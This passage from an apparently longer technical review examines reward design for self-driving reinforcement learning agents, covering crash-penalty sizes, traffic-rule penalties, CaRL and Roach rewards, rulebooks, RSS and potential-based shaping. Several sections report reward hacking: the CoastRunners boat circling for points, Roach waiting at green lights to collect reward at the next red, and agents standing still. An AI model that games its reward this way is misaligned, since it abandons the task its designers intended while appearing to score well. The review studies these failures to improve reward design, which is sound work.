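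Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained agents on a map of Tartu, Estonia. Their reward gives 0.25 points for each waypoint, and the waypoints are about five seconds of driving apart. At the strictest setting, it subtracts 2 points for a crash at 10 m/s, as much as eight waypoints earn.

The table applies the indifference formula to these four rewards, counting parking as 0. It leaves out minor terms such as comfort. It also leaves out the third reward's points for speed and progress, which would lower that reward's figures further.

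| Reward | Return for arriving | Return for a crash | Success rate at which driving equals parking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cornelisse and colleagues | 1 | −1 | 50% |
| *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* | 1 | −1 to −4 at 10 m/s | 50% to 80% |
| *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* | 25 | −10 (vehicle), −15 (pedestrian or cyclist) | 29%, 38% |
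| Sisask and colleagues, eight waypoints | 2 | −1 (halfway, at 10 m/s) | 33% |

The 38% figure means that driving earns the same reward as staying parked when the car hits five pedestrians or cyclists for every three arrivals. This describes only the reward, and a training method can restrain an agent in other ways. The reward used in Tartu works out to one crash per 400 metres, between the two strictest rewards in the older audit. These four designs give little reason to think the problem has gone away, though they do not amount to a new audit.

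The trained agents drive much better than these figures suggest. Cornelisse and colleagues tested theirs among vehicles that replayed recorded human driving. The agent caused a collision in 2.1% of scenarios, and in 0.6% to 0.7% when training also included 30 minutes to three hours of human driving data. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) report that Gigaflow, the system whose reward Sisask and colleagues followed, drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents. They give a figure of about 829,000 km per police-reported crash for US drivers. Gigaflow's figure comes from a simulator in which every road user was a copy of the same agent, set to prioritise safety.

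An agent can be this much safer than its reward requires because it rarely has to choose between crashing and parking. It can usually drive carefully and give up very little reward. In most training setups, a crash also ends the run, so the agent loses whatever it would have earned afterwards. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) reports that its agent learned to drive safely even with a crash penalty of zero, as long as no reward followed a collision.

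The size of the crash penalty affects whether the agent avoids small risks. Suppose that slowing down for a blind corner halfway through the 10 km trip reduces the agent's reward by 1 point because of the lost time. With no crash penalty, a crash there still forfeits the remaining 50 points, so slowing down increases the expected reward only if it lowers the chance of a crash by more than 2 percentage points. With a penalty of 5,000,000 points, it does so if it prevents one crash in about five million passes. An agent trained without the penalty would avoid obvious collisions but still take the corner too fast.

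Short benchmarks are unlikely to reveal this difference. *Driving is a Game* (2025) found that varying the weights in a planner's reward only slightly affected its benchmark performance, while removing whole terms did more harm. A test of a few thousand short scenes can show that a planner needs some collision term, but it can't distinguish a planner that crashes once per 50,000 km from one that crashes once per 500,000 km.

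### The beginner that will not move

Small crash penalties have a practical justification. An untrained agent crashes constantly, and if the penalty for each crash is very large, the quickest way to raise its return is to stop driving. It then never gets the practice it needs to become safe. Abouelazm and colleagues warn that the agent may also settle on never moving if progress has too little weight.

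An agent that crashes halfway on one trip in ten has an expected return of about −500,000 per trip when the crash penalty is 5,000,000. When the penalty is 100, its expected return is $0.9 \times 100 + 0.1 \times (-50) = 85$, so it keeps driving.

Knox and colleagues reply that this is an argument about training, and that the true reward should not depend on how well the current agent drives. They suggest starting from a policy that can drive reasonably well, or starting with a low crash penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves. In the 10 km example, parking becomes the better option when the penalty exceeds 200 for an agent that crashes once per 20 km, or 10,000 for one that crashes once per 1,000 km. The designer can keep the penalty just below this threshold as the agent improves, until the penalty reaches its true value of 5,000,000. If the designer stops before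 then, the agent goes on the road trained with too low a crash penalty.

An agent also learns little from crashes when they are rare, but large simulations have reduced this problem. A full Gigaflow training run covers 1.6 billion km in under 10 days. Even at one crash per 500,000 km, a run would include 3,200 crashes.

### Penalising risk before the crash

A crash penalty of any size comes too late for the agent to learn from it which earlier decision was dangerous. It can also fail to prevent a crash when the agent loses points for waiting. Abouelazm and colleagues describe an agent whose path is blocked by a stationary obstacle. If the agent loses 1 point per second of waiting and 100 points for a crash, it loses fewer points by hitting the obstacle than by waiting two minutes. A larger crash penalty only lengthens the wait before crashing becomes the better option, so they don't penalise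 the agent for running out of time.

They also add a penalty for risk, which grows as the car gets too close to something. Along the direction of travel, for a car following another, it is

$$P_{\text{risk}} = \left[\left(\frac{\text{gap}}{r}\right)^4 + 1\right]^{-4}$$

where $r$ is the desired gap. The penalty is 1 when the cars touch, 0.78 at half the desired gap and 0.06 at the full gap. One version of the penalty uses a fixed $r$ of 2 metres. Another calculates $r$ from a worst case in which the car ahead brakes as hard as it can, while the agent first accelerates for its reaction time $\rho$ and then brakes gently:

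$$r = v\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v + a\rho)^2}{2b} - \frac{v_{\text{lead}}^2}{2B}$$

The agent's speed is $v$ and the leading car's is $v_{\text{lead}}$, $a$ is the agent's acceleration, $b$ is its gentle braking and $B$ is the leading car's hard braking. The paper sets the response time to 0.3 seconds and $a$, $b$ and $B$ to 6, 4 and 8 m/s². With both cars at 6 m/s, the desired gap is then 7.4 metres. Unlike time to collision, this calculation penalises tailgating.

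Abouelazm and colleagues trained three agents to cross intersections without traffic lights in CARLA. All three received the same rewards for arriving and crashing. In the lightest traffic, an agent rewarded only for progress and obeying traffic rules crashed on 42.5% of trips. Adding terms for driving style and comfort reduced this to 35.5%, and adding a risk penalty reduced it to 19.6%. But the risk penalty also made the car leave the road more often, on 7.3% of trips instead of 0.2%, probably because the agent swerved to keep its distance. Crashes and road departures together still fell from 35.7% to 26.9% of trips. Changing what the reward measured clearly helped, but this failure rate is still far too high for carrying passengers.

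### Pricing everything in money

Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every attribute in the same unit, so that the designer can add them without inventing weights. The return would then be the expected change in net profit across all stakeholders. Fuel, tyres and repairs already have prices, but for other outcomes the designer would estimate how much people would pay to obtain or avoid them.

Governments already put a monetary value on preventing a death, called the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation's figure for 2020 was \$11.6 million. If 100,000 people would each pay \$116 to remove a one-in-100,000 risk of dying, together they would pay that amount to prevent, on average, one death. Knox and colleagues were surprised at how easily some non-financial outcomes could be priced, but they knew of no driving agent trained on a reward that used such prices.

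The crash penalty is easier to judge when converted to money. If the 10 km trip earns 100 points and is worth \$20 more to the passenger than staying at home, each point is worth 20 cents. A crash penalty of 100 points is then equivalent to \$20, which is clearly far too low, and a penalty of 5,000,000 points is equivalent to \$1 million.

Pricing crashes would not necessarily make rewards strict enough. Suppose one crash in 200 kills someone. At \$11.6 million per death, deaths add \$58,000 to the cost of an average crash. If the trip is worth \$2 per kilometre, driving breaks even with staying at home at one crash per 29,000 km. Injuries and repairs would raise this distance, but the average crash would have to cost \$1 million to raise it to 500,000 km. The figure is low partly because it compares driving with leaving the car parked. Most passengers could take a taxi with a human driver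 instead, and if the two rides are otherwise equal, any price on crashes favours the safer one. The comparison with a parked car is therefore only a minimum test of a reward function, and a designer should also compare the agent with the ride it would replace.

Some people object to weighing lives against time or money at all. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that some values can't be measured against each other, and that argument applies here. One reply is that any agent that trades safety for time already gives each a relative weight, whether or not someone wrote it down. *Ethics2vec* (2025) infers such weights from behaviour. It compares ten ways of controlling a car's speed by how much each one raises accident risk to reduce the risk of arriving late. The most careful ones speed up only when this saves an enormous amount of time. But finding the weights an agent acts on doesn't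 show that they are right, or that the same weights suit every situation.

Willingness to pay also depends on wealth, so a reward based directly on it would value a rich passenger's minute more than a poor passenger's. Using one official figure for every death removes this bias for deaths but not for time or comfort. Adding up profit across stakeholders also lets the passenger's gain cancel out a risk to someone who gains nothing from the trip. The value of a statistical life describes what people pay to avoid small risks. It is little help in deciding how a car should treat a particular pedestrian already in its path, since hardly anyone would accept certain death for \$11.6 million.

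A designer can also train a policy without fixing the weights. Gigaflow gives each simulated driver random weights and supplies them to the policy as an input, so an operator can change the driving style later without retraining. Knox and colleagues think this flexibility would be useful when fuel prices change. The operator still has to choose the weight on crashes before the car sets off.

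## Penalties for breaking traffic rules

Most traffic offences do not end in a crash. If a reward contains only a crash penalty, an agent has no reason to stop at a red light when the junction is empty. Many designers therefore penalise the offence as well. The size of this penalty is even harder to choose than that of a crash penalty, because most people want a car to break a traffic rule now and then, while nobody wants it to crash.

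### Why obedience is hard to score

A designer could try copying the law's punishments for traffic offences into the reward. Knox and colleagues found these punishments hard to add up, because some are fines, some are hours lost to police and courts, and a few may be time in prison, with no obvious conversion between them. The punishments also leave out the burden on everyone else, including the police. A designer who adds that burden to the reward has to check that the collision penalty does not already include it.

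The designer would also need a record of the driving laws and penalties in every region. One reward in the survey favours driving in the right-hand lane when it is free, which only some US states require.

Even if every punishment were converted into money, the reward would probably penalize offences too lightly, because the police miss most of them. Suppose the fine for running a red light is \$200 and the police catch one offender in 1,000. The expected fine is 20 cents. If a passenger's time is worth 40 cents a minute, the agent gets more reward by running the light whenever the wait would be longer than 30 seconds.

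Good drivers also break rules for good reasons. When a stalled car blocks the lane, a sensible driver waits for a gap in the oncoming traffic and crosses the solid line. At a light stuck on red, the driver eventually looks both ways and goes. Other offences are just habit. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner et al., 2025) uses nuPlan, a simulator built from recordings of real drives. The recorded drivers regularly crossed red lights and stop lines, though labelling errors in the data explain some of these cases. They also obeyed the speed limit less well than almost all the software planners in the comparison.

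### A penalty is a price

Suppose a car loses 1 point for each second of its trip and 30 points for running a red light. Whenever the light will stay red for more than 30 seconds, the car gets a higher return by driving through. The designer may have meant the 30-point penalty as a prohibition, but because the rewards are summed, saving enough time outweighs it.

A penalty of 1,000 points keeps the car waiting at any normal light. But if the light gets stuck on red, waiting gives the higher return as long as the repair takes less than 1,000 seconds, so the car may block the road for nearly 17 minutes.

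Discounting makes this worse. With a discount factor of 0.99 per second, a car that waits forever loses only 100 points in total (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² and so on). If the penalty for running the light is 1,000 points, the car will never leave the broken light.

No single penalty suits both working and broken lights. The designer could reduce the penalty at broken lights, but the car would then need a reliable test for whether a light is broken. Whenever the test misclassified a working light as broken, the car could run that light and receive only the reduced penalty.

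### What published rewards charge

Liang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *CIRL*, trained an agent in the CARLA simulator, first by imitation of 14 hours of recorded driving and then by reward. Ten times a second, the agent receives the sum of these points:

| What the car does | Points per step |
|---|---|
| Drives along its lane | Its speed in km/h, up to 25 |
| Drives straight on at a junction | Its speed in km/h, up to 35 |
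| Turns at a junction | Its speed up to 20 km/h, then fewer points the faster it goes |
| Steers the wrong way for a turn | −15 |
| Steers sharply when it should go straight | −20 |
| Overlaps the pavement | −100 |
| Overlaps the opposite lane | −100 |
| Hits a vehicle or pedestrian | −100 |
| Hits anything else | −50 |

Running a red light has no penalty, because the reward has no term for it. A car driving along its lane at 25 km/h earns 100 points in 0.4 seconds, so the other penalties are less severe than they look.

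The penalty for being in the opposite lane applies at every step, so the total soon far exceeds 100. Suppose the car needs to spend three seconds in that lane at 25 km/h to pass a stalled vehicle. It loses a net 75 points on each of 30 steps, or 2,250 in all, and would need nine seconds of normal driving to earn them back. The discount factor is 0.9 per step, so a reward three seconds away counts for only 4% of its value. The car therefore gets a higher discounted return by standing behind the stalled vehicle forever, even if the trip is long enough to earn back the lost points.

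The same arithmetic gives a worse result when a pedestrian steps into the road. Suppose the car can avoid the pedestrian only by driving on an empty stretch of pavement for half a second. It loses 75 points on each of five steps and then gains 25 per step for the rest of the trip, for a discounted return of about −160. Hitting the pedestrian loses the car 100 points and ends the run, so it has a higher return. These results are derived from the formula, and an agent that had first learned from human drivers might well behave better.

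The penalties helped the agent learn. In a test with a single turn in an unfamiliar town, it completed 71% of trips with the full reward and 31% without the penalties for collisions and leaving the road. Dividing every term in the reward by ten lowered the success rate to 52%, even though this doesn't change the trade-offs between the terms. A designer who adjusts penalties until the success rate looks good may therefore be fixing a problem in the learning algorithm while leaving the trade-offs wrong.

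Other published rewards penalize driving on the wrong side much less. The CARLA reward that Knox and colleagues audited, which gives 1 point per metre, subtracts twice the change in the fraction of the car overlapping the opposite lane. A car that moves fully into the opposite lane loses 2 points and gets them back when it returns, whether it stayed there for 10 metres or 500.

Another reward in their survey gives 100 points for arriving, −10 for running a red light and −50 for a collision or for running out of time. Each of these events ends the run, so an agent that can no longer arrive in time can lose 10 points instead of 50 by running a red light.

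### Waiting for the next red light

A designer can also reward the agent for obeying. Roach, an agent that Zhang, Liniger and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-End Urban Driving by Imitating a Reinforcement Learning Coach*, trained in CARLA, shows how this can go wrong. Its name is short for "RL coach", because other agents then learned to drive from cameras by copying it. Most of Roach's reward came from driving at the right speed:

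$$r_{\text{speed}} = 1 - \frac{|s - s_{\text{desired}}|}{6}$$

Here $s$ is the car's speed in metres per second. The desired speed is 6 on a clear road and falls to 0 as the car approaches an obstacle, and red lights count as obstacles. The car therefore earns 1 point per step for driving at 6 m/s on a clear road or standing at a red light, and 0 for standing at a green light. Smaller terms penalise drifting from the route, pointing the wrong way and changing the steering abruptly. Running a red light or hitting something ends the run and subtracts $1 + s$ points, which is 7 points at 6 m/s.

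Jaeger and colleagues retrained Roach on a newer CARLA benchmark and found that it sometimes learned to wait at green lights. Lights in CARLA often stay red for a long time and green for a short time, so the car could wait through the green and earn reward during the next red.

Suppose a light is green for 5 seconds and then red for 30, with ten steps per second. An agent that waits earns nothing during the green and 300 points during the red. A beginner that sets off and crashes after 5 seconds earns 50 points and loses 7. An agent that drives perfectly earns 350 in the same time. Roach's discount factor of 0.99 per step changes the three returns to 58, 35 and 97 but keeps their order. Waiting is therefore better than driving only while the agent still drives badly. This is consistent with the later training, since in many of the runs the agent eventually stopped waiting at green lights.

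To discourage standing still, Zhang and colleagues ended the run with a 1-point penalty if the car stayed below 0.1 m/s for more than 90 seconds. But 90 seconds is 900 steps, and the agent discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step, so a penalty that far ahead counts for about a ten-thousandth of its size.

Some of the habit may have survived in one fully trained agent, which slowed from 4 to 3 m/s as it approached a green light and sped up to 5 m/s once past it. Jaeger and colleagues presume that it was trying to reach the light during its next red phase. It might also have been slowing for the junction, so the cars that stood still at green are stronger evidence of the habit.

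The designers wanted the car to stop at every red light it reached, but rewarding it for stopping also gave it an incentive to reach more red lights. A penalty for running red lights doesn't create this incentive, because the car gets no reward for stopping more often.

The rules for the desired speed also caused other problems. Zhang and colleagues report that Roach braked on motorways for cars in neighbouring lanes, because the obstacle detector had counted those cars as obstacles during training. Roach also tended to collide after right turns, where the detector's 40-degree field of view missed vehicles and pedestrians. The researchers suggested either a better detector or a reward without these hand-written rules.

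### CaRL: one reward and two kinds of penalty

Jaeger and colleagues chose to drop the rules. Their agent, CaRL, earns reward only for covering its route:

$$r_t = RC_t \times \prod p_t \; - \; T$$

$RC_t$ is the percentage of the route that the car completes in step $t$. Each $p_t$ is a soft penalty, a factor that is 1 when the car obeys a rule and lower when it doesn't, and the formula multiplies all of these factors together. A hard penalty ends the run, and $T$ is an extra deduction at that moment. In CARLA, the penalties are:

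| What the car does | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Drives on the pavement or in the oncoming lane | Factor of 0 |
| Drifts from the lane centre | Factor falls from 1 at the centre to 0 on the lane marking |
| Speeds | Factor falls from 1 at the limit to 0 at 8 km/h above it |
| Would hit something within a second at its current speed | Factor of 0.5 for the next 500 steps |
| Accelerates, brakes or turns too sharply | Factor between 0.5 and 1 for the next 500 steps |
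| Hits something or runs a red light | Run ends, $T = 1$ |
| Leaves the road, ignores a stop sign, strays 30 metres from the route or stands still for 90 seconds | Run ends, $T = 0$ |

The whole route is worth 100 points, and the car can earn the points for each stretch only once. Waiting at a green light earns nothing. A car that drives 4 km/h over the limit earns half the usual reward for that stretch and can't make up the loss by driving further.

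The soft penalties also let the car break a rule when it has to. It loses 2 points if it spends 20 metres of a 1 km route in the oncoming lane to pass a stalled vehicle, but if it waits behind the vehicle for 90 seconds, the run ends and it loses the rest of the route. At a broken traffic light, driving through and waiting both end the run. Driving through loses 1 more point, so the car waits and the passenger never arrives.

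A hard penalty takes away the reward the agent could still have earned, so the penalty for running a red light shrinks during the trip. It is 81 points when the car has covered 20% of its route, but only 2 points when it has covered 99%. This caused a problem in nuPlan, where every run lasts 15 seconds even if the car finishes its route sooner. A car that had finished had no more reward to lose, and the agents drove aggressively to make quick progress. Jaeger and colleagues fixed this by multiplying the usual reward by 0.4 and giving the car 0.4 points for every step it survived, up to 60 points per run.

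### What the simpler reward achieved

Jaeger and colleagues compared the two rewards using CARLA's driving score, which is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for every infraction. They varied the mini-batch size, the number of recorded steps the learning algorithm uses each time it adjusts the policy. Each score is an average over five training runs.

| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
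|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 | 2 |
| CaRL | 21 | 38 |

Roach's detailed reward worked better with small mini-batches. With larger ones, its agent stayed still on many routes, since a stationary car keeps a good position and heading. By the end of training, the agent had begun to accelerate but had not learned to steer.

Larger mini-batches matter because they let many simulators collect experience in parallel. Jaeger and colleagues later trained CaRL for 300 million steps, using mini-batches of 16,384 and a changed model with a wider view of the road, and reached a score of 64. The same model scored 31 after 10 million steps, so most of the gain came from the longer training and larger mini-batches. They did not train Roach's reward at that scale, but its collapse at a mini-batch size of 1,024 makes a good result unlikely. A planner built from hand-written rules scored higher, at 73, but it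 had information about the test scenarios that a real car would lack.

### CaRL and the parked car

CaRL's reward fails the parked-car test from the audit of older rewards. A car that crashes halfway earns 50 points and loses 1, for a return of 49, while a parked car earns 0. Jaeger and colleagues do not report this calculation, but it follows from their formula.

The paper's appendix defines $RC_t$ as a percentage, and the main text gives the total as 100, so the crash scores higher than parking. If $RC_t$ were a fraction of the route, the crash would score 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, and parking would score higher.

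Jaeger and colleagues deliberately kept $T$ small. They use it to rank some infractions as worse than others, and a large $T$, like a large crash penalty, would penalise an untrained agent for starting to drive. The designer could likewise raise $T$ as the agent improves.

The nuPlan version passes the test because it awards points for survival. A parked car earns 60 points, while a car that crashes halfway through both the route and the 15 seconds earns about 50. A perfect run earns 100, so driving and parking have the same expected reward at a success rate of about 20%, which is still an extremely lenient threshold.

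### Ranking the rules

A designer can rank the rules instead of setting a penalty for each violation. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes such a method, which the company nuTonomy used for its self-driving cars. Each rule is a function that measures how badly a trajectory violates it, with 0 for full compliance. For a 45 km/h speed limit, Censi and colleagues prefer to measure how long the car speeds, or that time multiplied by the largest excess over the limit. If the rule instead returned 1 for any speeding, a car that had to speed briefly would have no reason to slow down again. For collisions with people, Censi and colleagues suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies.

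A rulebook is a set of such rules with an order of priority. One trajectory is at least as good as another if, for every rule it violates more, it violates some higher-ranked rule less. When the rules form a single list, the planner compares trajectories on the top rule first and moves down the list only to break ties, so saving time cannot make up for violating a higher-ranked rule.

Censi and colleagues work through a case in which an obstacle, such as a stalled car, blocks part of the lane. The planner has four options:

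| Option | Blocked | Crosses the lane line | Passes too close | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: stay behind the obstacle | Yes | No | Yes | Shortest |
| B: squeeze past within the lane | No | No | Yes | Second shortest |
| C: cross the line | No | Yes | No | Third shortest |
| D: cross the line and swing wider | No | Yes | No | Longest |

Suppose the rulebook ranks not getting stuck highest and length lowest. A is then the worst option, and C is better than D because it is shorter. If keeping a safe distance from the obstacle ranks above staying in the lane, the car crosses the line and takes C. If staying in the lane ranks higher, the car squeezes past the obstacle and takes B. If neither ranks above the other, the rulebook doesn't determine whether the car should take B or C, and the developers must decide.

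This example leaves out oncoming traffic, so a real rulebook would put a rule against collisions at the top. A car going too fast to stop before an obstacle may then cross a double solid line if the other lane is empty, because avoiding a collision ranks above obeying the line.

A company can also write a base rulebook and add local rules for each country, or use driving data to set details such as how much room to leave. Censi and colleagues prove that adding a rule at the bottom preserves all of the rulebook's existing strict preferences between trajectories. Adding one higher up may not, so developers might have to recheck the whole order after a new law about something important.

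Strict ranking also has a drawback, because the smallest improvement on a higher rule outweighs any loss on the rules below it. If the rule about distance from the obstacle had no threshold, the car would keep moving further into the oncoming lane to gain another centimetre. Developers avoid this by setting thresholds, which can be as hard to choose as weights. The method also allows developers to combine rules of equal rank into a weighted sum, so they may still have to choose weights.

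A rulebook is also awkward to use as a reward. If the rules are added up with finite weights, a large enough improvement on lower-ranked rules can outweigh breaking a higher-ranked one, so the sum can't reproduce the strict order. Censi and colleagues instead pair rulebooks with a planner that searches for the trajectory that best respects the order.

### Safe distances and blame

Responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS) defines how carefully a car must drive and lets its planner choose freely within those limits. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed it at Mobileye, a company that makes driving technology, and described it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They start from the legal duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. A car can't guarantee that it will never be in an accident, because other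 cars could drive into it. RSS therefore aims to ensure that the car never causes an accident and that it allows for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. If every car followed the model, there would be no accidents.

RSS requires a car following another to keep a gap given by a formula of the same form as the one for the worst-case gap in Abouelazm and colleagues' risk penalty. With their values, which include gentle braking at 4 m/s² by the car behind, the gap is 23 metres when both cars travel at 14 m/s (about 50 km/h). If the car behind may brake at 8 m/s² instead, the required gap shrinks to 8 metres. The longer gap could encourage other drivers to cut in, while the shorter one relies on an emergency stop. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues leave values such as these braking rates to discussion with regulators.

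*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses a theorem prover, a program that checks proofs, to show that cars obeying the RSS rules for following do not collide. The proof applies to a model of the car's motion, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues likewise assume, in this part of their work, that the hardware and software work without error. Delavari and colleagues note that CARLA now includes a safety module based on RSS.

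Blame is harder to define than distance. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) points out that RSS permits assertive driving but forbids aggressive driving, and that the line between them depends on what a particular society accepts. *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (2018) adds delays to the model and finds that two cars in the same accident could then have different blame times, the moments used to judge whether each car followed the rules. It is also not obvious that every accident has a blame time.

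Avoiding blame can also conflict with reducing harm. Suppose the car can't stop before an obstacle in its lane, and swerving would hit an oncoming vehicle. Censi and colleagues show that a rulebook can reproduce RSS's behavior in this case by giving higher priority to avoiding collisions that are the car's fault than to avoiding collisions that someone else causes. The car then hits the obstacle, which seems right, since the oncoming driver did nothing wrong. But under a strict ranking, the car would also accept a severe collision that was someone else's fault to avoid a light scrape that was its own fault. This ranking protects the company from liability, but the passenger might well prefer the scrape.

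RSS also covers only part of the law. A car that runs a red light with no other traffic in sight endangers nobody, so a duty to avoid causing accidents doesn't require it to stop. The designer still needs a separate rule for red lights, with either a penalty for breaking it or a rank among the other rules.

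## Testing a driving reward for loopholes

A designer can find some faults in a reward function by reading it closely, but others appear only when a trained agent drives oddly. Knox and colleagues proposed eight checks for finding both kinds. One compares a crash with a parked car, and another uses the indifference point. The other six cover what each term measures, what the designer left out or counted twice, how they arrived at the numbers, whether they wrote down the whole problem, and whether the agent has found a loophole, a way to earn reward without driving well.

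### Before training

The designer first sorts the reward's terms into true reward and shaping. True reward measures outcomes that somebody cares about, such as arriving, crashing or burning fuel. Shaping is extra reward for behaviour that usually leads to good outcomes, such as staying near the middle of the lane. Designers add it to speed up learning while the agent still rarely reaches its destination. If a term is hard to classify, the designer can ask whether anyone would mind if it got worse and nothing else changed. A taxi company would mind a higher fuel bill, so fuel use belongs in the true reward. Nobody would mind if the car drove 20 centimetres left of centre and nothing else changed, so lane position is shaping.

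The distinction matters because an agent trades the terms of a reward against each other. Burning more fuel to avoid a crash is a good trade, and with the right weights the agent will make it. But a trade that raises a shaping term can make the drive worse. One reward in the audit penalised lane changes, which discourages a car from moving away from a weaving driver.

Knox and colleagues judged that 13 of the 19 publications in their audit used shaping, and that two more arguably did. Some of these rewards encouraged cars to overtake, to keep away from other vehicles or to steer straight at all times. Eight of the 13 were among the ten papers they studied closely. None of those eight separated its shaping from its true reward, and only two acknowledged using shaping. In one of the two, about a racing game, the researchers reported that their cars missed the best racing line partly because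 the reward kept them in the middle of the track.

The designer then compares the true reward with a list of outcomes, such as the eight attributes of a drive, to see what is missing. The designer also checks whether the reward counts anything twice, as it might by penalizing both collisions and repair costs. To avoid this, Knox and colleagues suggest splitting the collision penalty into harm to people and animals, damage to other objects, and damage to the car itself, and dropping the last part.

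The designer should also specify the full problem by writing down the reward function, the conditions that end a run, the discount factor and the length of a time step. Of the ten papers, only Liang and colleagues' *CIRL* gave all four. Even the time step can change which behaviour earns the most reward. A reward of 1 point per step adds up to 10 points a second at ten steps per second and 20 points a second at twenty, while a crash penalty of 100 points stays the same. A designer who doubled the step rate only to make the car react faster would also halve the crash penalty relative to the reward for driving.

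A tester can rank more drives than a single pair such as the crash and the parked car. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduces a metric for how closely a reward function's ranking of sets of trajectories matches a human stakeholder's preferences. The metric is only as reliable as the preferences the stakeholder gives.

### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Knox and colleagues recommend using a shaping method that comes with a guarantee. The best-known guarantee is a 1999 result by Ng, Harada and Russell. The designer gives every situation $s$ a number $\phi(s)$, called its potential, which says roughly how promising the situation is. At each step the agent receives the true reward plus

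$$F = \gamma\,\phi(s') - \phi(s)$$

where $s$ is the situation before the step, $s'$ is the situation after it and $\gamma$ is the discount factor.

Suppose a car enters a roundabout at point A, which has a potential of 0. One step later it reaches point B, which is next to its exit and has a potential of 10. The discount factor is 0.9 per step. Moving from A to B earns $0.9 \times 10 - 0 = 9$ points. If the car misses the exit and goes back to A, it gets $0.9 \times 0 - 10 = -10$ points, which count as −9 because they come one step later. The lap therefore adds nothing to the return, however often the car repeats it.

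A plain bonus of 9 points for reaching B has no such deduction, so circling forever would be worth about 47 points after discounting. If leaving the roundabout earns 40 points and ends the run, a car that leaves on its first lap gets $9 + 0.9 \times 40 = 45$ points, less than it would get by circling. With potential-based shaping, leaving is worth 36 points and circling 0, the same as with no shaping.

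The same cancellation happens on any trajectory. Adding up the discounted shaping over a run through situations $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_n$ gives

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \gamma^t \big[\gamma\,\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^n \phi(s_n) - \phi(s_0)$$

because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the designer sets the potential to 0 wherever a run ends, only $-\phi(s_0)$ remains. The agent can't change where it starts, so shaping adds the same amount to the return of every policy and leaves their ranking alone. The agent still benefits during training, since it gets a signal at its first step towards the exit.

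The potential has to be 0 after a crash as well as after an arrival. If a wrecked car kept the potential of the place where it crashed, crashing near the destination would earn more than crashing near the start, and the shaping would change the task.

The guarantee concerns only the best policy, so it doesn't cover how an agent will drive halfway through training, and it can't fix a bad true reward. It also means this kind of shaping can't discourage harmful behavior. The CARLA reward that returns its 2-point penalty when a car leaves the opposite lane has almost this form, so it penalizes a long stay there no more than a short one. To discourage time spent in that lane, a designer needs to include a term for it in the true reward.

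### The boat that circled for points

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known example of a learned loop, in an agent trained to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it. The researchers had assumed that an agent with a high score would finish the race.

The agent instead found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and hit three targets, timing each lap so that the targets had just reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way. The agent still scored 20% higher on average than human players, and higher than it could have by completing the course in the normal way.

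Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI Finds A Way* that a designer has to examine the environment as well as the reward function. Giving points for items along a path seems a reasonable way to encourage an agent to follow it only if the items don't reappear. The boat would probably not have learned to circle if the targets had been laid out differently or if there had been no lagoon. A driving reward such as CaRL's avoids this particular loop because the car can earn the points for each stretch of its route only once.

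Knox and colleagues saw no such blatant loophole in the driving research they reviewed. They suspect that researchers noticed the worst loopholes and adjusted the reward before publishing.

### Tuning by trial and error

Eight of the teams in the audit described how they designed their rewards. All eight wrote a weighted sum, trained an agent with it, and changed the weights or terms until they were satisfied with how the agent drove. Knox and colleagues object that this changes the problem to suit one solution. They accept such tuning when the designer adjusts only shaping that is separate from the true reward, or when watching the agent changes the designer's mind about what the task should measure.

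In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) tested this kind of tuning on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent has 200 steps and should spend as few of them hungry as possible. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. A reward function for this task is four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

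The researchers trained agents with 5,196 such reward functions and ranked the functions by how well the agents did the task. They then changed the discount factor or the learning rate, which controls how much the agent adjusts after each experience, and ranked the functions again. The rankings were almost unrelated, with correlations between 0.04 and 0.12 on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. One reward function produced roughly 87,000 to 102,000 steps without hunger during training with a discount factor of 0.8, but only 5,000 to 20,000 with a factor of 0.99.

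A reward function can thus overfit, meaning that it works with the settings the designer used but fails with others. In driving, Roach's reward similarly scored higher than CaRL's with small mini-batches but far lower with large ones. This risk matters in practice because designers usually tune a reward on short training runs and then train the final agent for much longer.

In the second part of the study, 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning each had an hour to design a reward function for the same task. Of the 30, 97% added shaping, although every available algorithm could learn without it. More than half (53%) submitted a reward whose best policy failed at the task in some layouts of the grid. Twenty-two people had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in at least the easy layouts. Fifteen of them had overfitted, meaning that a reward they had tried and dropped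 did much better than the one they submitted when used with at least one standard algorithm.

One participant gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry, and −1 for being both. The agent receives these points at every step, so its best policy is to stand at the water and drink forever, collecting 0.3 each time, even though the points seem to rank the conditions sensibly by how pleasant they are. Most participants (83%) judged conditions one by one in this way, and only 30% mentioned how rewards add up. The designers whose reward encouraged a car to wait for the next red light had the same problem.

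Most participants were students, and a company has far longer than an hour to work on a reward. But a company also has to set many more than four numbers, and it can't measure success with a count as simple as the number of steps without hunger.

### After training

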